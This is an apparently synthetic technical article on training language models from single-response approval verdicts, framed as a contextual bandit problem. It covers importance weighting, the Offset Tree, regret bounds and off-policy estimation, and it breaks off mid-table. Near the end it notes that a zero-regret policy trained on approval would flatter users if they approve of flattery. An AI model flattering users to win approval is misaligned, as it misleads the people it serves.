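# Training language models on approval or disapproval of the one response shown

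## Learning when only the shown response is judged

Training on verdicts is a way to improve a language model, the program that writes a chat assistant's responses, based on whether users approve of those responses. The assistant shows one response to a user's question, and the user may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath it. Developers collect many of these verdicts and adjust the model so that later responses win more approval. But the model could have answered the same question in many other ways, and nobody learns how the user would have judged them.

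Learning theorists encountered the same gap in online advertising. They call this partial information "bandit feedback", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler who plays one machine learns what it pays but nothing about the others.

### A model of the data

Beygelzimer and Langford (2008), in *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels*, start from a website that picks an advertisement for each visitor. The visitor clicks or does not click, and the site never finds out whether a different advertisement would have done better. They describe such data as the outcome of three steps:

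1. An unknown probability distribution $D$ produces a context $x$ and a list $r$ with one reward for every possible response. The learner sees only the context.
2. A policy already in use picks one response, $y$.
3. The learner sees the reward $r(y)$ of that response and no other.

For an assistant, the context is the prompt and the conversation so far. The reward is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, though Beygelzimer and Langford allow any reward from 0 to 1. They also assume a finite number $k$ of choices.

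Step 1 assigns a reward even to responses that no user sees. Those rewards are hidden, but assuming they exist gives a definite meaning to how well a different policy would have done with the same users.

A policy is a rule or probability distribution for choosing a response given a context, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Take an invented case in which many users ask how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the assistant only ever gives one of three responses:

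| Response | Probability that the assistant shows it | Share of users who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| "Boil it for six minutes." | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Boil it for twelve minutes." | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "It depends on the egg." | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The policy in force while the verdicts come in is the logging policy, $\mu$, and the middle column describes it. The display probability is the probability with which the logging policy chose the response that the user saw:

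$$p = \mu(y \mid x).$$

Most of the literature calls this number the propensity. A user who read "six minutes" read a response with a display probability of 0.1.

The value of a policy is the average reward it earns:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_{(x,r)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(y)\,].$$

With verdicts as rewards, this is the share of responses that users would approve if every user gave a verdict. (Beygelzimer and Langford write the formula for policies that always give the same response to the same context; the version above also averages over the policy's own randomness.) The logging policy in the example has a value of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.48. A policy that always answered "six minutes" would have a value of 0.9, and no policy could do better. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy:

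$$\mathrm{reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \eta(\pi') - \eta(\pi).$$

The regret here is 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.42. Theorists prefer regret to the plain rate of disapproval because some disapproval is unavoidable. One user in ten dislikes even the best answer about the egg, however good the learning method is. The theory's main guarantees, called regret transfer bounds, therefore put an upper limit on a policy's regret that depends on the regret of an ordinary classifier or predictor.

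After a thousand users, the log would hold about 100 verdicts on "six minutes" (90 of them approvals), 200 on "twelve minutes" (40 approvals) and 700 on "it depends" (350 approvals). Simple counting is then enough to identify "six minutes" as the best response, but only because users keep asking the same question and the logging policy shows each response some of the time. In advertising, as Beygelzimer and Langford note, contexts are "unique or nearly unique for every decision", and long conversations repeat even less. A learner therefore has to generalise from similar contexts, using classification and regression algorithms. If the logging policy had never shown "six minutes", even a million verdicts would contain no direct evidence of its merit, and no algorithm could make up for that. Coverage is how well the logged responses include those that a better policy would give.

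If the learner also controls what users see next, the problem becomes a contextual bandit. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, define it as a repeated game. In each round the learner observes a context, chooses an action and observes the result of that action only:

$$(x_t, r_t)\sim D,\qquad y_t\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x_t),\qquad \text{observe only } r_t(y_t).$$

They count losses where Beygelzimer and Langford count rewards, which changes only the sign. Such a learner has to divide its rounds between exploration, trying responses of uncertain merit, and exploitation, showing the response that looks best so far. Its regret adds up over the rounds, so every poor response it shows counts against it.

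A developer who trains on a log of past feedback can no longer explore by choosing which responses to show, because users have already seen them. Beygelzimer and Langford call this the non-interactive version of the contextual bandit problem. A complete log entry $(x, y, r(y), p)$ contains the context, the response shown, the verdict and the probability of showing that response. Logs of user feedback often lack this probability. For example, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, assume that each entry contains a prompt, a response and a reward, and that the logging policy is unknown.

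### Correct answers, comparisons and verdicts

Verdicts carry less information than the data most machine learning relies on. In supervised classification, the learner would be given the correct answer to the egg question, "six minutes", and that one label would be enough to mark every other response as wrong.

Preference data give the learner a comparison instead. Someone reads "it depends on the egg" and "boil it for twelve minutes" side by side and prefers the first. The comparison ranks the two responses but doesn't show how good either one is. Both may be bad, and Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators sometimes compare responses that are all incorrect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that trains assistants on human judgements, usually uses comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from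 Human Feedback* (2023) describes learning from them as a variant of the bandit problem in which the system produces at least two responses per context. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, call this variant by its established name, dueling bandits. They also show that a comparison can come from a single response, since a user who edits a draft before sending it has in effect ranked the edited text above the draft.

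A verdict on one response rates it without ranking it against others. If a user asks how long to boil an egg and presses thumbs down on "it depends on the egg", we learn that the response fell short, but not whether the same user would have liked "six minutes". Approval leaves a similar gap, because the user might have approved of several other responses or liked one of them more. Two verdicts amount to something like a comparison only when they concern the same context, which is rare.

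Beygelzimer and Langford call an example of this kind a partial label because it reveals the reward of only one choice. Elsewhere in machine learning, the same phrase means a set of candidate labels of which one is correct, as when an annotator writes "six or seven minutes". The two meanings overlap if exactly one of $k$ responses is acceptable, since disapproval of one response then leaves the other $k-1$ as candidates. They don't overlap for open-ended questions, where many responses are acceptable, so a reader who sees "partial-label learning" in a title should check which problem the paper addresses.

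### Why assistants mostly yield verdicts

A conversation normally shows one response at a time, so to obtain a comparison the developer must generate a second response and ask the user to read both. Some products do this. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two responses, and image generators routinely show several pictures. But for chat models in public use, Lambert lists a positive or negative mark on a single response among the most common techniques. Richemond and colleagues observe that most data from user logs do not come in pairs, and that paid raters generally make the pairwise comparisons. They add that comparisons get harder as models improve, because two strong responses are difficult to tell apart. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise describe binary approval data as more abundant than preference data, and cheaper and faster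 to collect.

Users rate only a small fraction of the responses they see. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers with thumbs buttons on every response, and found ratings on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant receive a "Love Reaction", a heart that users can attach to a response. That still yields a thousand hearts per million messages without paying annotators. A service with heavy traffic can collect enough feedback at such rates, but a small one probably cannot. In either case, the users who give feedback may not be representative of those who don't.

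Feedback can also come from sources other than buttons. Han and colleagues define a user signal as any function that maps a context and a response to 0 or 1. Their examples include whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message and whether the user comes back the next day. All of these fit the three-step model, provided that the signal concerns the response in question. The next-day return is a doubtful case because it may depend as much on the user's workload as on what the assistant wrote.

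### Language models as policies

Bandit theory was developed for choosing from a short list of options, but it can apply to a language model if the whole response counts as one choice. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces this idea to machine translation before large language models, when researchers treated a complete translated sentence as a single bandit action and improved the system with sparse, noisy feedback from users.

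A language model produces a response token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the context and the tokens so far, and draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of these token probabilities, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) sets out:

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \mu(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

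Suppose the egg assistant begins with "Boil" with probability 0.3. After "Boil it for", it continues with "six" with probability 1/3 and "twelve" with probability 2/3, and every other token is certain. Then "Boil it for six minutes" has a display probability of 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, as in the table. A developer who kept the old model and its sampling settings can later compute this probability for any logged response. It is much smaller for real text. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a display probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

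One could also treat each token as a separate action, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) does. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward is zero until the token that ends the response, when the reward for the whole response arrives. Within a single response, this is equivalent to treating the whole response as one action, because each new state is just the old one with the chosen token added, so the tokens fully determine the path. *REBEL* (2024) uses this fact to collapse the sequence into one "arm" of a bandit, and notes that the number of arms grows exponentially with response length. A thumbs-down does not indicate which word displeased the user, so the whole response is the natural unit for verdicts.

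The agreement does not hold for conversations with several turns. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats a single-turn task as a contextual bandit, but a multi-turn task as having real transitions, because what comes next depends on more than the model's own output. Lambert describes standard RLHF as the single-turn case, in which prompts come from a fixed dataset and no response determines the next prompt.

### Two assumptions

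Two assumptions in the data model are easy to overlook, because they sit inside the phrase "drawn from $D$".

The *fixed-distribution assumption* is that every context and its list of rewards come from the same distribution, each draw independent of the others:

$$(x_t, r_t)\sim D \ \text{ independently, for } t = 1, \dots, n.$$

The *no-carry-over assumption* is that the reward of a response does not depend on what users saw earlier or on how developers trained the model in the meantime. Writing $H_t$ for that whole history, for every response $y$:

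$$\Pr(r_t(y)=1 \mid x_t, H_t) = \Pr(r_t(y)=1 \mid x_t).$$

Strictly, independent draws from one $D$ already imply that there is no carry-over. This condition is still worth naming separately because carry-over has different causes and remedies from other changes in the distribution. If students arrive in September with new kinds of question, the distribution changes for reasons unrelated to the policy, and collecting fresh data fixes the problem. But if users enjoy a compliment the first time and are tired of it by the fiftieth, the policy itself has changed the rewards, and it may change them again after each round of retraining.

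Conversations can violate both assumptions. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) models a user who marks each response as satisfactory or not and continues if dissatisfied, so each response becomes part of the next context. Turns within a conversation are therefore not independent, though whole conversations may still be. A new policy with better opening responses would also face different second questions from those in the log. Beygelzimer and Langford recognized this problem and called the straightforward extension of their method to several steps "not compelling" because its guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of steps.

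The classic experiments do not test carry-over. Beygelzimer and Langford, like Bietti and colleagues, took ordinary datasets with known correct answers, let the algorithm choose, and hid the outcome of every other choice. Because the labels were fixed, earlier choices could not change later feedback, as repeated compliments might with a real user. Bietti and colleagues used more than 500 datasets and acknowledge that their set-up avoids difficulties of real deployments, such as distributions that shift over time.

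Developers can apply this theory to language models in roughly three ways. They can weight each verdict by the inverse of the probability that the response was shown, which stays closest to the original mathematics. They can train a reward model to predict approval and then train the language model on its predictions, as Han and colleagues did. Or they can train directly on approved and disapproved responses without using display probabilities, as Ethayarajh and colleagues and Richemond and colleagues propose. How well these methods work depends on whether guarantees for $k$ choices are meaningful when there are too many possible responses to count, on which verdicts are logged, and on whether approval is a fixed reward that a developer should want to maximise.

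## What a reduction to classification guarantees

A reduction lets a developer train on verdicts with an ordinary classification algorithm. It converts each log entry into a labelled example, and the algorithm trains a classifier on those examples. The developer then uses the classifier as a policy, showing the response it predicts as the label for each context. The conversion is the hard part because a verdict on one response doesn't identify the best response, as a label would.

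A classifier trained only on approved responses, with each treated as the right answer, can learn to choose a worse response because the logging policy showed it more often. Suppose an assistant has two possible responses to a question, A and B. It shows A to 900 of 1,000 users, chosen at random, and 60% of them approve. It shows B to the other 100, and 80% approve. B is the better response, but the log contains 540 approvals of A and only 80 of B, so the classifier would answer A.

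### Weighting by display probability

Zadrozny (2005), in *One-Benefit Learning*, corrects for this with weights. Her main example is direct marketing, where a firm sends each customer one of several catalogues. She turns each log entry $(x, y, r, p)$ into an example with label $y$ and weight $r/p$, then trains a classifier to maximize the total weight of the examples it labels correctly.

In the A/B case, each approval of A has weight 1/0.9 and each approval of B has weight 1/0.1. The totals are 540/0.9 = 600 for A and 80/0.1 = 800 for B. We would expect each response to get this many approvals if all 1,000 users saw it, and B now has the higher total.

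To see why this works in general, fix a context and its hidden rewards. Let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and take a policy $\pi$ that gives one response per context. Averaging over the logging policy's choice of $y$ gives

$$\mathbf{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{r(y)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}(\pi(x)=y)\right]=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{r(y)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}(\pi(x)=y)=r(\pi(x)).$$

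The display probability cancels. After a further average over contexts, the result is the value of $\pi$, even though no user ever saw a response from $\pi$. Classification algorithms minimise mistakes, so the version they need adds up the weight of the examples on which $\pi$ disagrees with the label:

$$\mathbf{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{r(y)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}(\pi(x)\neq y)\right]=\sum_y r(y)-r(\pi(x)).$$

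The sum on the right is the same for every policy. The policy with the smallest weighted loss therefore has the highest value, and the gap in weighted loss between two policies equals the gap in their values.

Such an estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many possible logs. An estimate from any single log can still be wrong, and B's total of 800 comes from only 100 users. The cancellation also requires a display probability above zero. Zadrozny notes that if the logging policy never shows a response in some context, the method converges to the best policy among those that never give that response in that context.

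Zadrozny tested the idea on simulated customers, because a simulator can generate each customer's reaction to both marketing actions, which gives a policy's true value. One classifier had a true average benefit of 192.74 per customer. The plain average over customers whose logged action matched the classifier's choice was 180.74, and the weighted estimate was 191.86. In another setting the plain average was too high, at 115.65 against a true 107.21, while the weighted estimate was 107.85. The plain average is inaccurate because the classifier and the log may agree more often for some kinds of customer, such as rich ones. Zadrozny had to estimate the display probabilities from the data, and in this simulation the estimates were good enough.

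### Removing the weights

Many classification algorithms count all mistakes equally and handle weights badly or not at all. Costing, a 2003 method by Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, removes the weights by rejection sampling, keeping each example with a probability proportional to its weight.

An approval of B weighs nine times as much as an approval of A, so Costing could keep all 80 approvals of B and keep each approval of A with probability 1/9, which leaves about 60. An unweighted algorithm would then train on 80 approvals of B and about 60 of A, the same ratio as 800 to 600. Sampling this way discards most of the data, so Costing repeats the draw several times, trains a classifier on each sample and averages their predictions.

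Beygelzimer and Langford use a "folk theorem" to connect the two problems. Let $P$ be the distribution of weighted examples, $\bar w$ their mean weight, and $Q$ the distribution of the examples that survive the sampling. Then for every classifier $c$

$$\Pr_{Q}[c(x)\neq y]=\frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbf{E}_{P}\big[w\cdot\mathbf{1}(c(x)\neq y)\big].$$

A classifier's regret on the weighted problem is thus $\bar w$ times its regret on the unweighted one. In the A/B case, answering A is wrong on 80 of the 140 surviving examples and answering B is wrong on 60, so the classifier that answers A has a regret of 20/140, or about 0.143. The mean weight $\bar w$ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 per log entry. The product of the regret and the mean weight is 0.2, exactly what users lose when they get A instead of B.

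### The offset for two responses

Weighting by $r/p$ gives every disapproval a weight of zero. In the example, 380 of the 1,000 verdicts drop out of training. Beygelzimer and Langford's Binary Offset algorithm puts them to use. Code the two responses as $1$ and $-1$. The algorithm turns each log entry into an example with

$$\text{label}=\operatorname{sign}\big(y\,(r-\tfrac12)\big),\qquad \text{weight}=\frac{|r-\frac12|}{p}.$$

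If the user approves, the label is the response shown. If the user disapproves, the label is the other response, as if the user had seen and approved that one. Costing then removes the weights as before.

| Log entries | Number | Label | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shown, approved | 540 | A | 0.5/0.9 | 300 |
| A shown, disapproved | 360 | B | 0.5/0.9 | 200 |
| B shown, approved | 80 | B | 0.5/0.1 | 400 |
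| B shown, disapproved | 20 | A | 0.5/0.1 | 100 |

A has a total weight of 400 and B has 600. A classifier that answers A is wrong on 60% of the weight, and one that answers B is wrong on 40%, so the binary regret of choosing A is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The policy regret is also 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

A dislike of A can be counted as a vote for B, even though the same user might have disliked B as well. A user who dislikes both responses adds to B's total after seeing A and to A's total after seeing B, and dividing by the display probabilities makes these two contributions equal on average. Users who like both responses cancel out in the same way, so only users who would approve of exactly one affect the expected difference between the totals.

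That cancellation is the heart of the theorem. Write $Q_D$ for the distribution of binary examples that the algorithm creates from a problem $D$. For every classifier $c$, Beygelzimer and Langford prove

$$\mathrm{reg}_{\text{policy}}(c,D)\;\le\;\mathrm{reg}_{\text{binary}}(c,Q_D).$$

For the proof, fix a context and its rewards, and write $u^+$ for $u$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The display probabilities cancel as they did above, so the expected weights on the two labels are

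$$W_{1}=\big(r(1)-\tfrac12\big)^+ +\big(\tfrac12-r(-1)\big)^+,\qquad W_{-1}=\big(\tfrac12-r(1)\big)^+ +\big(r(-1)-\tfrac12\big)^+.$$

Since $u^+-(-u)^+=u$, subtracting gives

$$W_{1}-W_{-1}=\big(r(1)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(\tfrac12-r(-1)\big)=r(1)-r(-1).$$

When a classifier picks the worse response, the weighted loss it adds therefore equals the expected reward it gives up. This makes the weighted regret equal to the policy regret. Adding the two weights gives

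$$W_{1}+W_{-1}=\big|r(1)-\tfrac12\big|+\big|r(-1)-\tfrac12\big|\le 1,$$

because no reward is more than ½ away from ½. The mean weight $\bar w$ is then at most 1, and by the folk theorem the policy regret, $\bar w$ times the binary regret, cannot exceed the binary regret.

If every verdict is 0 or 1, the sum is exactly 1 and the two regrets are always equal, as they were for A and B. Beygelzimer and Langford call the result surprising because the learner has strictly less information than in ordinary binary classification. $W_1$ and $W_{-1}$ also no longer contain the display probabilities, so the logging policy does not affect which binary problem the learner faces, though it does affect how noisy the logged data about that problem are.

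Changing the offset from ½ to 0 turns the algorithm into Zadrozny's weighting for two responses. The mean weight can then reach 2, which doubles the bound. However, choosing A loses users 0.2 under either method, which is 1.4 × 0.143 with an offset of 0 and 1 × 0.2 with an offset of ½. The smaller factor helps only if the learner gets its regret as low on the offset problem as on the problem without an offset.

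Beygelzimer and Langford also support the offset with a result about the number of examples needed. When exactly one of the two responses is right and the logging policy shows each half the time, a disapproval identifies the right response as surely as an approval does. The offset method therefore recovers the correct label from every entry, and its guarantee is the same as the standard one for fully labelled data. Without the offset, sampling discards about half the entries, so the method needs roughly twice as much data.

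The created labels are noisy, and even the classifier that always answers B is wrong on 40% of the weight. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues point out in *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) that a guarantee stated in error rates becomes empty on problems like this. They also show how a reduction can fail even when its classifiers are as good as possible. One-against-all trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. If three labels are right with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best answer to each question is "no", which leaves a random pick among the three. That pick is right a third of the time, whereas always picking the first label would be right 40% of the time. Binary Offset cannot fail in this way, because zero binary regret guarantees zero policy regret.

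### The Offset Tree for more than two responses

Beygelzimer and Langford arrange the $k$ responses in a knockout tournament, placing them at the leaves of a balanced binary tree. Each of the $k-1$ internal nodes is a match between the winners of its two branches, and a binary classifier predicts from the context which of the two has the higher expected reward.

Training runs from the leaves to the root. A log entry counts as an example for a match only if the response shown has won all its earlier matches in that context. The label and weight then follow the same rule as for two responses. The label is the branch of the shown response if the reward is at least ½ and the opposite branch otherwise, and the weight is $|r-\frac12|/p$.

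The egg question from earlier had three responses, with approval rates of 0.9 for "six minutes", 0.2 for "twelve minutes" and 0.5 for "it depends". Suppose the first classifier compares "six" with "twelve", and the second compares the winner with "it depends". Of the 1,000 log entries, the first classifier trains on the 300 for "six" and "twelve", and their weights favour "six" by 850 to 150. The second trains on the 100 entries for "six" and the 700 for "it depends", and the weights favour "six" by 700 to 300. Per user, these margins are 0.7 and 0.4, exactly the differences in approval rate. The second classifier doesn't use the 200 entries for "twelve" because that response has already lost.

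To choose a response for a new context, the policy starts at the root and follows each classifier's prediction down to a leaf, which takes ten predictions when there are 1,024 responses. A training example involves only the matches between one leaf and the root, so training on an example and choosing a response each take $O(\log_2 k)$ work. The best alternatives that Beygelzimer and Langford knew of needed work proportional to $k$.

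The guarantee is

$$\mathrm{reg}_{\text{policy}}(\pi_c,D)\;\le\;(k-1)\,\mathrm{reg}_{\text{binary}}(c,Q_D),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the policy that the classifiers define and the binary regret is an average over all the matches. The proof first shows that the regret of the tournament's winner is no larger than the sum of the weighted regrets of its matches. It builds this up one match at a time:

- If the best response in a subtree lies in the branch of the subtree's winner, the match at the top adds no regret.
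- If the best response lies in the losing branch, the total regret has two parts. One is the regret already present inside the losing branch. The other is the difference in expected reward between that branch's winner and the overall winner, which is at most the weighted regret of the match between them.

The mean weight of each of the $k-1$ matches is at most 1, as with two responses, so the folk theorem gives the factor $k-1$.

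Suppose the first egg classifier wrongly picks "twelve minutes". The final then correctly picks "it depends", so the policy regret is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The first match has a weighted regret of 0.7 and the final has none, so the average binary regret is 0.35 and the bound on policy regret is 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. The actual regret is smaller because "it depends" is a better answer than "twelve minutes".

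Beygelzimer and Langford show that the median reward for the context, which is not always one half, is the offset that gives the smallest factor. They also advise pairing responses that tend to earn similar rewards. If users approve of most of what they see, the median reward is 1. With that offset, approvals have zero weight, so the classifiers learn only from disapprovals.

### How it compares with other reductions

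Importance weighting also extends to $k$ responses. Zadrozny's method then creates a weighted problem with $k$ labels, Costing removes the weights, and a further reduction turns the result into binary problems. Beygelzimer and Langford analyse this route with the all-pairs method, which trains a classifier for every pair of labels and picks the label that wins the most comparisons. They prove a bound of

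$$\mathrm{reg}_{\text{policy}}\;\le\;k(k-1)\,\mathrm{reg}_{\text{binary}}.$$

One factor in the bound comes from the mean weight, which equals the sum of all $k$ rewards and can be as large as $k$. The other factor, $k-1$, comes from the all-pairs step. With ten responses, the bound multiplies binary regret by 90, while the Offset Tree multiplies it by 9. Beygelzimer and Langford knew of no other way to reduce the $k$-label problem to binary problems that would close this gap.

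The factor of $k$ is a worst case, though. If exactly one response is acceptable in each context, the rewards sum to 1 and the factor for importance weighting also falls to $k-1$. The Offset Tree has the better guarantee when users would approve of several responses, as they often would in conversation. (For the simplest approach of all, predicting each response's reward and choosing the highest, Beygelzimer and Langford prove a bound that grows with the square root of the predictor's regret.)

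No reduction to binary classification can improve on $k-1$. The proof uses $k$ equally likely contexts. In each context, one response earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and the logging policy picks a response uniformly at random. With $k=10$, nine log entries in ten record a reward of 0.

Suppose a classifier ignores its training data and always outputs the labels that the reduction would create from an entry with reward 0. It is right on those nine entries in ten, so its binary regret is at most 0.1. But its outputs carry no information about which response is right in which context, so any policy built from them earns a reward one time in ten, while the best policy earns one every time. The policy regret is 0.9, nine times the binary regret. For general $k$, the same calculation gives a ratio of $k-1$.

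The result covers reductions that process one log entry at a time and treat the classifier as a black box. It limits what anyone can prove without knowing how the classifier learns. Real classification algorithms use their training data, and a policy built with one may do much better than the bound guarantees.

### Experiments

Beygelzimer and Langford found little public data with real partial labels, so they used 13 multiclass datasets and hid all but one reward per example. The correct class had a reward of 1 and every other class had 0. They trained on two-thirds of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged over ten random splits. The Offset Tree and importance weighting both used decision trees as their binary classifiers. The regression column below gives the best of four versions that predict rewards.

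| Dataset | Choices | Examples | Importance weighting | Regression | Offset Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 8 | 336 | 31.2% | 33.8% | 23.1% |
| glass | 6 | 214 | 59.4% | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| soybean | 19 | 683 | 65.3% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| pendigits | 10 | 10,992 | 10.3% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| letter | 25 | 20,000 | 35.5% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| satimage | 6 | 6,435 | 17.0% | 17.9% | 18.5% |
| page-blocks | 5 | 5,473 | 4.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

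The Offset Tree had a lower error rate than importance weighting on seven of the 13 datasets and a higher one on the other six. Its wins were larger, up to nine percentage points, while its biggest loss was about two and a half. But the largest wins came on small datasets. The glass test set, a third of the data, has only about 71 examples, and the reported averages have no measure of spread. The Offset Tree did better than regression on every dataset except satimage and page-blocks.

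Each example in these datasets has exactly one correct class, so the worst-case factors for the Offset Tree and importance weighting are both $k-1$. The near tie between the two methods is therefore unsurprising. The experiments don't test problems with several acceptable responses, where the two bounds differ.

A second test compared the Offset Tree with the Banditron on 673,768 Reuters news articles in four categories. The Banditron is an online algorithm from 2008 that adapts the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, to bandit feedback. It had an error rate of 16.3% after one pass over the data. The general Offset Tree had an error rate of 18.6%, and a version specialised for data with little or no noise had one of 10.72%.

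The specialised version drops the division by the display probability. If some classifier is right on every example, it is the best classifier under any weighting of the examples, so the weights only add variance. The Reuters categories nearly meet that condition. The specialised version also reduced its exploration faster than the general one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

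User verdicts are rarely so clean, and dropping the weights can then reverse the answer. In the A/B case, the unweighted offset labels give A 540 + 20 = 560 votes and B 360 + 80 = 440, so the classifier would choose A, the worse response. The general version, with its 18.6%, is therefore the relevant one for ordinary approval data.

### From the bound to a good policy

A regret transfer bound is informative only if the classifier's binary regret is small. With ten responses, guaranteeing a policy regret of at most 0.05 requires a binary regret below about 0.0056. With 101 responses, a binary regret of 0.01 allows a policy regret of 1, so the bound rules out nothing. An assistant that writes free text has vastly more than 101 possible responses.

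The theorem also does not show that the classifier can reach a low regret. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues stress that regret measures the distance to the best of all possible predictors, including ones that the chosen algorithm could never represent. A reduction may create problems that are hard for that algorithm. In their example, three classes lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A linear classifier can separate any pair, but it cannot separate class 2 from the other two because it cuts the line only once. They also warn that errors can compound when some learning problems depend on the solutions to others. The Offset Tree has this dependence, because the results of early matches determine which options are compared in later ones.

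Other theoretical work studies how many verdicts a learner needs. The learner usually succeeds if its classifier's error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable in a given class of classifiers. Unlike the regret bound, these results assume that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Most also assume that the learner can choose which response to test, which a developer with an old log cannot do.

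The simplest strategy is to guess uniformly among $K$ labels. If one label is correct, a guess finds it with probability $1/K$, so the learner needs about $K$ verdicts to replace each fully labelled example. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) improves on this when some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. The paper's learner uses its first verdicts to train a predictor that shortens the list of plausible labels for each context to about $K/2$. It then tests only labels on the shorter list, and repeats the process until one label remains.

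They also determine, up to logarithmic factors, how many verdicts any such class requires. The number depends on how many alternatives differ from one another in only one context, because a wrong guess eliminates just one of them. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) shows that far fewer answers can be enough if the learner may ask whether the correct label is in a chosen group, because one answer can then eliminate many candidates. Asking about a single response is the least efficient question of this kind, since a thumbs-down rules out only that response.

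When no classifier is perfect, the uniform strategy needs on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ verdicts. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, reduce this to the order of $K^9+1/\varepsilon^2$. Their algorithm first finds a way of guessing that keeps the weights from growing too large, then trains on correct guesses weighted by the inverse of their probability, much as Zadrozny does. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the $K^9$ term hardly matters, and learning takes about as many verdicts as it would full labels. With ten labels, however, $K^9$ is a billion, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ exceeds it only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00003.

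The improvement also relies on each example having one correct label. For general contextual bandits, where every response has its own reward, about $K/\varepsilon^2$ examples are still needed in the worst case. Approval of chat responses looks more like this general problem. If mistakes made during learning count, as they do in a live service, the number of labels matters even when only one is correct. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that over $T$ rounds the regret against a large class of classifiers grows at least like $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

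*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as proving a theorem, where a limited number of different answers are all correct. Its guarantees require about $k$ times as many examples when the learner gets verdicts as when it sees every correct answer. But verdicts can also teach what demonstrations cannot. Suppose a learner knows that one of two cases holds. In the first, answer 1 is correct in every context, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the context. In the second, only 2 and 3 are correct, and both are correct in every context. With one verdict on answer 1, the learner can identify the case and then always answer 1 in the first or 2 in the second. If a teacher instead demonstrates one correct answer per context and never happens to demonstrate 1, the learner cannot tell the two cases apart.

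Even a learner with unlimited data and zero regret would only maximise the reward it was given. The theorems hold for any reward between 0 and 1, whatever it measures. If users approve of flattery more often than of accurate criticism, the policy with zero regret flatters them.

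## First view: weight each verdict by how likely its response was to be shown

Importance weighting requires responses to be chosen at random, and an assistant that samples its responses already does this. Zadrozny had to estimate her display probabilities from the data, but a language model computes them as it writes, so the developer only has to save them with each response. Calculating how likely a different model would have been to write the same text takes one pass through that model, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* notes is typically much faster than generating the text.

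With these numbers, a developer can use last month's verdicts to estimate how often users would approve of a model that no user has seen. The estimate is unbiased if the display probabilities are correct, coverage is good, the distribution of users is fixed and there is no carry-over. It requires no assumptions about what people like or why, and it uses data that the service already produces. Being able to make this estimate is the best argument for treating an assistant as a contextual bandit.

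The saved display probabilities must match the ones the assistant actually sampled with. Temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random, changes every display probability, and settings that exclude unlikely tokens reduce some to 0, which limits coverage.

### The off-policy estimate and its gradient

Zadrozny's estimate counts a log entry only if the new policy would give exactly the logged response. A language model gives each response with some probability, so each entry now counts in proportion to that probability:

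$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}.$$

This estimate is off-policy because it concerns $\pi$ but uses responses from the logging policy $\mu$. It is right on average because, as before, the display probability cancels.

Take the thousand verdicts on the egg question, and a candidate model that says "six minutes" half the time:

| Response | Approvals in the log | Display probability | Probability under the candidate | Ratio | Weighted approvals |
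|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes" | 90 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 450 |
| "Twelve minutes" | 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| "It depends" | 350 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 200 |

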